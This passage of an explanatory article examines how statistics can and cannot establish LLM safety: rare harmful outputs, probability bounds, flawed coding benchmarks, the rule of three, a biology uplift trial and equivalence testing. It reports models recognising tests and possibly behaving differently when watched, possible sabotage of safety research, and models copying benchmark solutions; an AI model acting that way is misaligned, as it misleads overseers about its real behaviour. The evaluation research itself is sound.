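| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's greedy responses to 98% of these requests were harmless. A tester who saw only greedy responses might have reported that the model never answers those requests harmfully, which would have been wrong for most of them.

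Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the grader, which was another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of the requests would seem to have a harmful response even if no model ever gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's error rate was lower than this. Only 17.9% of the requests appear in the last column for Olmo, so if the grader's mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one of Olmo's responses in 50,000. Its error rate could still be higher on the other models' responses.

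Rates this low matter because people use the models so much. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query will produce one a day on average if it gets a million queries a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect behavior unseen during development to become prominent once a model is widely used.

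Not every system samples plainly, and some of the alternatives can make the probability of an output exactly zero.

With greedy decoding, the same prompt always gets the same response if the computer calculates the same scores each time, so a single run shows what the model does with that prompt. "Never outputs X in response to these 313 prompts" is then a universal claim about a finite set of prompts, and a tester can prove it by running all 313.

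Truncated sampling also makes some strings impossible, because it discards tokens at each step and a string that needs a discarded token cannot occur. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes a third method, sparsemax, which replaces softmax with a formula that can give low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. Rounding can have the same effect. At a temperature of 0.2, a token that scores 21 points below the best has a weight of e^-105 relative to it, which a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers stores as zero.

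However, truncation excludes particular strings, and a harmful answer can usually take many forms. If even one of these forms remains possible, the probability of a harmful answer is still positive.

A hard filter is a program that checks each response and blocks it if it contains, for example, the exact password. If the program is correct and nobody can bypass it, we can prove from its code that no user will receive that exact string. But a user may still persuade the assistant to spell the password backwards. And if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

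### Contradicting a claim about a rate

No finite sample of outputs contradicts a claim about a rate strictly between 0 and 1. But someone who has the model's weights can calculate the probability of any response to a given prompt without sampling, just as someone could open Neyman and Pearson's bag and count the balls instead of drawing a few.

Suppose a developer claims that the probability of a harmful response to a certain prompt is at most one in 10 million. A tester finds three different harmful responses and calculates that their probabilities add up to four in 10 million. The model can give only one response at a time, so the probability of a harmful response is at least this sum. If her calculation is correct, the developer's claim is false, and the result can't be due to chance.

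Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, turned this into a search method. They treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. The full tree is far too large to explore, so they look for harmful branches:

1. They average the model's internal activity over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, and take the difference between the averages as the "harmful direction".
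2. They repeatedly extend the branch that scores best on a combination of its probability and its closeness to this direction.
3. When the grader calls a branch harmful, they stop extending it and add its probability to the total.

The total can never exceed the true probability of an output that the grader classifies as harmful. The harmful direction only guides the search. If it's a poor guide, the method finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower but still correct.

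They tried this on Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For one prompt, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would give a harmful response was at least 5.95 × 10^-7, at temperature 0.8 and with only the ten most probable tokens kept at each step. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful response and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 4.9% for this probability. The calculated bound contradicts a claim of "at most one in 10 million" for this prompt and these settings, but not a claim of "at most one in a million".

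The comparison with sampling makes the method look better than it is, because the sample was small. An upper limit of 4.9% after no harmful responses implies a sample of about 73 responses, but a tester would need about 1.7 million on average to see an event with a probability of 5.95 × 10^-7. Many of the other bounds were much lower, some of them 10^-39 or less. Bounds that low prove that a harmful response is possible but are of no practical use.

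In some settings, sampling gave a much higher lower bound than calculation did. With one prompt at temperature 1, 8.6% of the responses sampled from Llama 3.1 8B counted as harmful, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.4%. The calculated lower bound was about 4 in a billion. Both bounds can be correct, because the search had found only a tiny part of the total probability of harmful responses. A developer who had only the calculated bound would not have known how often the model failed.

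The greater weakness is the grader, which in nearly all of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments counted a response as harmful if it contained any word or phrase from a short list. Such a grader flags a warning that uses a listed term and misses a dangerous response that uses none. The proof therefore gives a lower bound on the probability that the model uses a listed term, and readers have to judge separately how well the list captures harm.

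A better grader would also make the method harder to apply. The search stops at the first harmful beginning and counts all its continuations as harmful. This works when the grader checks for listed words, since a word that has appeared stays in the response. But a grader that judges meaning might not count every continuation as harmful, because the rest of a response can retract a harmful beginning.

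*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) avoids this problem by grading only complete responses, and it calculates lower and upper bounds on the failure rate. Its program always works on the most probable unfinished response, and tracks the total probability of acceptable, unacceptable and unsettled responses. Suppose these totals for a prompt are 95%, 2% and 3%. The failure rate is then at least 2%, and at most 5% even if every unsettled response turns out to be bad. The calculation refutes "at most 1%" and proves "at most 5%", neither of which a sample could do, and it leaves "at most 3%" open.

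Wadhwa and colleagues applied their method to five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in tests for private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did. They also note that a method with only a lower bound, like that of Nazeri and colleagues, can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

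These proofs cover one prompt at a time. To draw a conclusion about a whole population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues take a random sample, which makes the conclusion statistical again. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of a set of adversarial contexts are risky. The number of possible responses also grows exponentially with their length, so for long responses most of the probability may remain unsettled. A calculation is not currently possible for the network attack, because a run can take 100 million tokens and the model's next action depends on what the simulated machines send back.

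As with any falsification, someone can still dispute the premises. The calculated probability applies to the deployed product only if the developer runs the same weights with the same sampling settings. In every case, it also depends on the grader's verdicts being correct.

### False counterexamples

A single instance settles the first three claims in the table only if it is genuine. The network attack is a clear case because the model either obtains the protected data or doesn't, but software tests are less reliable than they look.

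SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, and developers long used it to measure how well models write code. The model gets a description of each bug and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model can't see. "This model can fix all 500 bugs" is a claim about a fixed set of bugs, so a single genuine failure on a fair attempt would count against it.

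In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly in tests that reject correct solutions:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that a programmer was free to choose. One test looked for a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned.
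- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1% had various flaws.

If a model fixed one of these bugs correctly and the tests rejected the fix, the recorded failure was a false counterexample.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, where we should expect more flaws than in the rest of the set. But that is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model that fixed every bug exactly as described would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the remaining failures may have been due more to the tests than to the models.

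The audit also found the opposite error. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained information about it from the project's release notes. OpenAI concluded that the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Such a success proves that the model can pass the test, but not that it can fix a bug it has never seen.

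OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later wrote that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation because roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

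Grading errors do the most damage to universal claims. Suppose a program that looks for leaks of the password wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. In a test of 500 conversations, these errors add about one percentage point to the measured leak rate, which matters if the limit is 1% but hardly matters if it is 20%. But the program has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one clean conversation. Until a tester checks the flagged conversations, the program will almost certainly appear to refute the claim that the assistant never leaks the password, even if it is true.

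## What a test shows when it finds no failures or no difference

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful response to any prompt in a test. This result lets a tester reject failure rates above a limit calculated from the number of prompts, but it cannot prove that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each prompt with probability p, and the prompts are independent. The model passes a single prompt with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n of them with probability

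P(clean run) = (1 − p)^n

Kaur applies this formula to several public benchmarks, including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would fail about a thousand times in a million conversations, but it has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing all 520 prompts. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs 2,995 prompts.

We can also turn the formula around and ask which failure rates would make a clean run improbable. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

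p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. If the true rate were any higher, the probability of finding no failures would be below 5%, so the tester can reject every higher rate at the 5% level.

When p is small, the bound is about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ 3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. If the password assistant gets through 500 conversations without a leak, the tester can reject every leak rate above 0.6%, which is good evidence for the developer's claim that the rate is at most 1%.

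The table shows the bound for four test sizes, and how often a model with a given failure rate would pass each test with no failures.

| Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 78% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.01% | 12% | 81% |
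| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 37% |

The largest benchmark that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A benchmark of this size is good for detecting failures that occur once in 100 prompts, but it will usually miss those that occur once in 10,000.

The 3 in the rule of three applies to a one-sided 95% bound when a test finds no failures. A 99% bound is about 4.6/n. A two-sided 95% interval, which reserves half of its 5% for errors in the other direction, ends at about 3.7/n. The test is still useful if the model fails once, which raises the one-sided 95% bound by a little more than half, to about 4.7/n, or 0.91% for 520 prompts.

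Like an error level, the 95% confidence level is a property of the procedure, not of a particular result. If a firm tests only models that fail on 1 prompt in 100, the bound of 0.57% is too low for every model that passes all 520 prompts.

### How far a clean run shifts belief

The upper bound excludes high failure rates, but we can't use it to judge how strongly to prefer one of the remaining rates to another. For that we need a likelihood ratio, which compares two rates. Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company that may benefit if people doubt the standard benchmarks, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

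Take a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rival rate of 1 in 2,000. The probability of 520 clean prompts under the first rate, divided by their probability under the second, is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the lower rate a probability of 56%, so the 520 prompts provided only weak evidence for it.

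If the model fails on exactly one of the 520 prompts, that failure is twice as probable at the higher rate. This gives a ratio of 2, which the 519 clean prompts reduce to 1.54. The same reader should then give the higher rate a probability of 61%, which is a larger shift than the clean run produces, though both shifts are small.

At higher failure rates this changes. The table gives the odds that each result adds for one of the two rates.

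| Rates compared | 520 clean prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

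When one possible failure rate is twice the other and both are low, we expect a clean run under either, so a clean run is almost no evidence about which is correct. A failure is still twice as probable under the higher rate, however low both are. With 520 prompts, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run if the higher rate is below about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence if it is above that.

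Kaur emphasizes this second case in reply to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. When the higher failure rate is 1%, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure (on a logarithmic scale). This is correct but easy to misread, because both results are evidence for the *lower* rate, as Kaur notes and the first row of the table shows. One failure is surprisingly few for a model that fails on 1% of prompts. A clean run is stronger evidence for the lower rate than one failure is for the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

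The weight of a single failure also depends heavily on the choice of half the rate as the rival. If we compare 1 in 1,000 with 1 in a million instead, one failure in 520 prompts favors the higher rate by almost 600 to 1. The change barely strengthens the evidence from a clean run, which favors the lower rate by 1.7 to 1. No rival could push that ratio higher, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts already has a 59% chance of a clean run, and a model that never fails has a 100% chance. Kaur's conclusion about clean runs therefore depends less on the choice of rival than the conclusion about failures does.

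Kaur derives the likelihood ratio a developer needs before releasing a model from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. She should allow the release only if the odds for safety are at least 100 to 1, so she needs a ratio of 100. If the rival hypothesis is half the failure rate being tested, a run with no failures reaches this ratio after 915 prompts for a tested rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

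If 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone can run, a test with no failures cannot double the odds when the failure rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that if a danger is that rare, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates well.

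### Estimating failures too rare to see

A test that finds no failures records a harmless response in the same way whether the model gave harmful responses a probability of 1% or almost zero. Someone who can see the model's probabilities can learn more. She can add up the probabilities of the harmful responses she has found to get a proven lower bound on the total probability of a harmful response, as with the search methods described earlier. She can also estimate the total, even if it is far too small for harmful responses to show up in ordinary samples. Researchers have several ways to do this, and each relies on an assumption that a simple count of failures doesn't need.

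*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the prompts in a test to a larger set. Some prompts are much more dangerous than others, so the paper measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behavior. The highest elicitation probability is usually higher in a larger set of prompts, and the paper found that it rises in a regular way. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks toward zero by roughly the same factor.

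For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. A developer whose worst test prompt works once in 10,000 tries should then expect the worst of 100,000 user prompts to work about once in 60.

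Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because a computer can calculate it in a single step. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

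The method assumes that the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution and that ten values are enough to locate its tail. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. An attacker who changes his prompts after seeing what the model refuses breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular model gets billions of prompts. They expect the line to extend that far, but they could not check.

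**Importance sampling.** Angell and colleagues, whose 10,000 samples per request exposed so many rare failures, also developed a cheaper way to find them. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a "harmful direction" to its internal activity while it writes. The copy gives harmful responses often. They sample from the copy, and then correct for the fact that the original model would have given the same responses much less often:

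estimated failure rate = average of [P_original(response) / P_copy(response)] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

Suppose half of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of those harmful responses. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If that is the true rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original would contain no harmful responses about 95% of the time, and the tester would then learn only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

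This works only if the copy can produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by designing the copy so that it never completely rules out anything the original might write. But if the original sometimes fails in a way that the copy almost never does, a few hundred samples will usually miss that kind of failure, and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires the model's weights and a reliable grader. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is enough to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000 but not some of the smaller estimates they report, such as 5 in a trillion.

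They also found that a precise estimate for one prompt may be of little use. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings. The first estimate was accurate only for that exact wording, so a developer who reported it would have badly underestimated the risk when people ask the question in other ways.

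**Splitting.** We can also break one very rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly common. A chance of 1 in a billion is the product of nine chances of 1 in 10, and a tester can estimate a chance of 1 in 10 from a thousand samples. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this idea, called adaptive multilevel splitting, to the event that a model's top choice for the next token is one particular rare token. Their procedure is roughly this:

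1. Draw many samples of the model's internal activity and score each by how close the rare token is to being the top choice.
2. Set a threshold that some of the samples exceed, and record what fraction that is.
3. Discard the samples below the threshold, copy the others, and make small random changes to the copies that keep them above it.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the rare token is the top choice, and multiply the recorded fractions together.

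The samples in step 1 come from a statistical distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the model's real internal activity, so any error in the fit affects the estimate. The procedure may also arrive at a pattern of internal activity that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu tested the procedure only on models with one to four layers, for events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Earlier researchers had found the true probabilities by running more than four billion random inputs, which gave only about four occurrences of the rarest events.

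Parulekar and Liu compared their estimates with those from three older methods. Two of these search for inputs that trigger the event. For the rarest events they often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which shows no more than an ordinary test that finds no failures, though it takes more work. The third method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method, splitting, was less biased than the third, but its errors varied more from token to token. They accept that someone who fears a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. They also state that their estimates do not certify a model as safe.

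Dorman and colleagues avoid the fitted distribution by working with complete texts. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors unusual texts. They then correct for the bias this rule introduces. They used this method to estimate how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read. So far they have shown the method only on that small model, and it requires a great many samples.

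These methods can reach much rarer failures than counting can, but they give estimates rather than a bound like the rule of three. If the prompts are independent and the grader is right, that bound is wrong in at most 5% of tests, however the model's failures are distributed. An extrapolated line has no such guarantee. A developer can sensibly use it to decide where to test more, but it would be foolish to stop testing because of it alone.

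### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model fails less often than the old one. Each model answers the same number of prompts, and the old one fails five times while the new one never does. If the models were equally reliable, each failure would have been about as likely to come from either model, so the chance that all five came from the old one would be 1 in 32, or 3%. That is low enough to reject equal reliability in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With four failures against none, the chance is 6%, so the result is "no significant difference", even though only the old model failed.

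To detect a real improvement reliably, the tester needs a larger sample than one might think. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts per model is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α and z_β are points on the bell curve that depend on the error level and the power. For a one-sided 5% level and 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, we get

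n = 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025 ≈ 3,700

At that size, the tester should expect about 37 failures from the old model and 18 from the new one. Kaur finds that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts has a power of only 23%, so it would miss a halving of the failure rate more than three times out of four. If the old model fails once in 1,000 prompts, she needs about 37,000 prompts per model to detect a halving.

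Bounding one model's failure rate at 1% takes less than a tenth of the prompts that each model needs for the comparison. A run of 299 prompts without a failure is enough to reject a rate of 1% or more. A developer may therefore be able to show that both models fail on fewer than 1% of prompts, but not which model is better.

### A trial that found no significant difference

A test with low power will usually find no significant difference, whether or not a difference exists. Readers often conclude from such a result that the two things being compared are the same. This mistake matters a great deal when the question is whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous biology.

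*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory, where they worked alone on tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence (they produced a harmless one). Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

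The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

With 4 successes against 5, the ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This is true as a description of the nine people who finished, but as a claim about what the models can do for novices, it is stronger than the main result supports. They acknowledge in their discussion that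 having so few successes limits what anyone can learn from that result.

The trial was well designed, but the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed, in which case about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

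They also built a statistical model that combines all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. In this model, access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval again includes both no uplift and a doubling. Under the model, the probability of *some* uplift is about 86%, which is quite different from the impression that "5.2% against 6.6%" gives. However, they chose this analysis after the trial and picked the model from several candidates, so it deserves less trust than a prediction fixed in advance.

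Other results also suggest that the models helped. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, with a p-value of 5.9%. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger and the p-value was 2.5%. Someone who looks only at statistical significance would conclude that the models helped in the second analysis but not in the first, though the evidence is nearly the same in both. Participants with language models were also further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Together, these results make a modest benefit seem more likely than none.

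The benefit was clear on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out. Models may well help a lot with the first and only a little with the second. But the lack of a significant effect in the laboratory trial does not by itself show that the second benefit is small.

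### Equivalence testing

To show that a difference is small, a developer has to test the hypothesis that it is large and reject it, which is called equivalence testing. She first chooses a margin, m, the smallest difference that would matter. She then tests the hypothesis that the difference is m or more. If the test rejects this hypothesis, she concludes that the difference is smaller than m.

She can't use this method to show that the difference is exactly zero, for the same reason that no number of tosses can show that a coin is exactly fair.

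Suppose the developer wants to show that a new model's failure rate is not higher than the old one's by 0.5 percentage points or more. The easiest way is to calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies below 0.5. Whether the difference is statistically significant is a separate question, which depends on whether the interval includes zero.

| 95% interval for the increase in the failure rate | Significant difference? | Can she reject "an increase of 0.5 points or more"? |
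|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.3 points | No | Yes |
| −0.2 to 1.4 points | No | No |
| 0.1 to 0.3 points | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 to 1.4 points | Yes | No |

A report would describe both of the first two rows as "no significant difference". In the first row the developer has good evidence that the new model is not much worse, while in the second she has hardly any evidence either way. The third row shows a real deterioration that is too small to matter by her standard.

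If both models fail on 1% of prompts, a tester needs about 4,900 prompts per model for an 80% chance of rejecting an increase of 0.5 percentage points or more at the 5% level. To show that the rates are within 0.5 points of each other, she must also reject a decrease of 0.5 points or more, which raises the requirement to about 6,800 prompts per model. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so ruling out an increase of 0.1 points or more would take about 122,000 prompts per model.

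Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an uplift, not to rule one out. Using the main outcome alone, the p-value for the hypothesis that language models at least double a novice's chance of completing the core tasks is roughly 7%, so the trial narrowly fails to reject a doubling. They also claim that uplift of more than 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely. This is the closest the paper comes to an equivalence result, but it depends on the statistical model they chose afterwards.

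A trial would have to be much larger to reject a doubling. If language models made no difference and about 6.6% of novices succeeded either way, the trial would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of rejecting a doubling, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. If language models multiplied the success rate by 1.4, close to the estimate from that study, the trial would need about 1,200 people in each group, because 1.4 is closer to 2 than 1 is. Giving 2,400 novices eight weeks of laboratory time is not realistic. A trial with easier tasks, on which more people succeed, would need fewer participants, but it would no longer measure the ability that people are worried about.

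The choice of margin matters as much as the sample size. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always find one that her model meets. Even a developer acting in good faith can choose a margin that seems strict but is too wide. For example, if the old model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a new model that fails nine times as often is only 0.8 percentage points worse, so with enough prompts it will pass a test with a margin of one percentage point.

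## Errors that the stated error level does not cover

After 500 conversations without a leak, a tester can reject every leak rate above 0.6% at the 5% error level, but that level covers only bad luck in the sample. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble those users will have, that the assistant behaves in a test as it does in use, and that the tester planned one test and scored it correctly. These assumptions often fail in tests of AI systems.

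More data do not help when they do. Suppose a test measures a rate p on average, and this differs from the true rate by b. With n conversations, the typical error (the root mean square) is

√( p(1 − p)/n + b² )

If p is 1% and b is half a percentage point, the typical error is 0.67 points with 500 conversations and 0.50 points with 50,000. Collecting a hundred times as much data removes nearly all of the error due to chance but does not reduce b.

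### Test prompts that differ from real use

Suppose the assistant leaks the password whenever someone asks for it in Welsh, and never otherwise. If all the test prompts are in English, it will pass any number of them. After 10,000 prompts without a leak, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. But if users ask for the password in Welsh in 20% of their conversations, it will leak in 20% of conversations.

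Kaur gives the general form of this construction, which puts all the failures in a region of prompts that the test almost never samples and that users reach almost all the time. A clean run therefore puts no bound on the failure rate in use unless the tester adds an assumption about how use differs from the test. For example, the tester could assume that no kind of conversation is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. Each kind then contributes at most ten times as much to the failure rate in use as to the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% from 520 clean prompts becomes 5.7%. The Welsh requests break this assumption because they occur in use but never in the test.

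Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had typed to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the user queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures.

This comparison shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but few people would expect them to. Users ask about everything, so most of their queries are probably unlike one another too. Kaur notes that the benchmarks imitate attackers, and that an attack prompt can be far from ordinary chat but close to real attacks. Nobody, Kaur adds, has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with. Kaur thinks building one would do more good than making the benchmarks bigger.

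### A model that recognizes the test

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation may be a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reported in September 2025 that the share of cases with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

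Models can recognize tests far more often than they mention them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They searched its reasoning for mentions of being tested for alignment (whether it follows its intended goals). They also showed complete records of its work to separate copies of the model and had them classify each record as a test or real use.

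| What GPT-5.2 was working on | Its reasoning mentions an alignment test | A copy classifies the record as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 0.018% | 5.4% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 99.99% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1.2% | 100% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 0% | 100% |

The copies seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py".

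Recognizing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behavior as separate questions. But test awareness can change behavior. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity that represents test awareness, and the model's safety-relevant behavior changed. A model may behave better because it is in a test, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

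To see why a larger sample doesn't help, suppose an assistant leaks in a share f of real conversations, recognizes a share w of test conversations, and never leaks in those it recognizes. If it would leak at its usual rate in the others, the test measures

f × (1 − w)

With f = 5% and w = 99%, this is 0.05%. A test of 10,000 conversations will find about 5 leaks, and a test of a million will find about 500. The larger test gives the tester a very accurate estimate of 0.05%, but that is the wrong rate. If w is 100%, the assistant is certain to have a clean run, and so is an assistant that never leaks, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 however many conversations the tester runs.

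*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which four models did simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues accept that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, and that their tests would then miss it.

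They also point out that a test can still work when the model recognizes it. A model may suspect a test because the user or the tools seem fake, or because the task is unusual. If the same unusual task came up in real use, the model would presumably suspect a test there too and behave the same way. Suspicion caused by the task therefore matters less, provided that the test and real use contain the same mix of tasks. Tests for sabotage do not meet this condition, because models are probably not yet used for most of the high-stakes tasks that worry people.

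### Prompts that resemble one another

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that passes one version will probably pass the others, so 500 prompts contain less information than 500 independent ones. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

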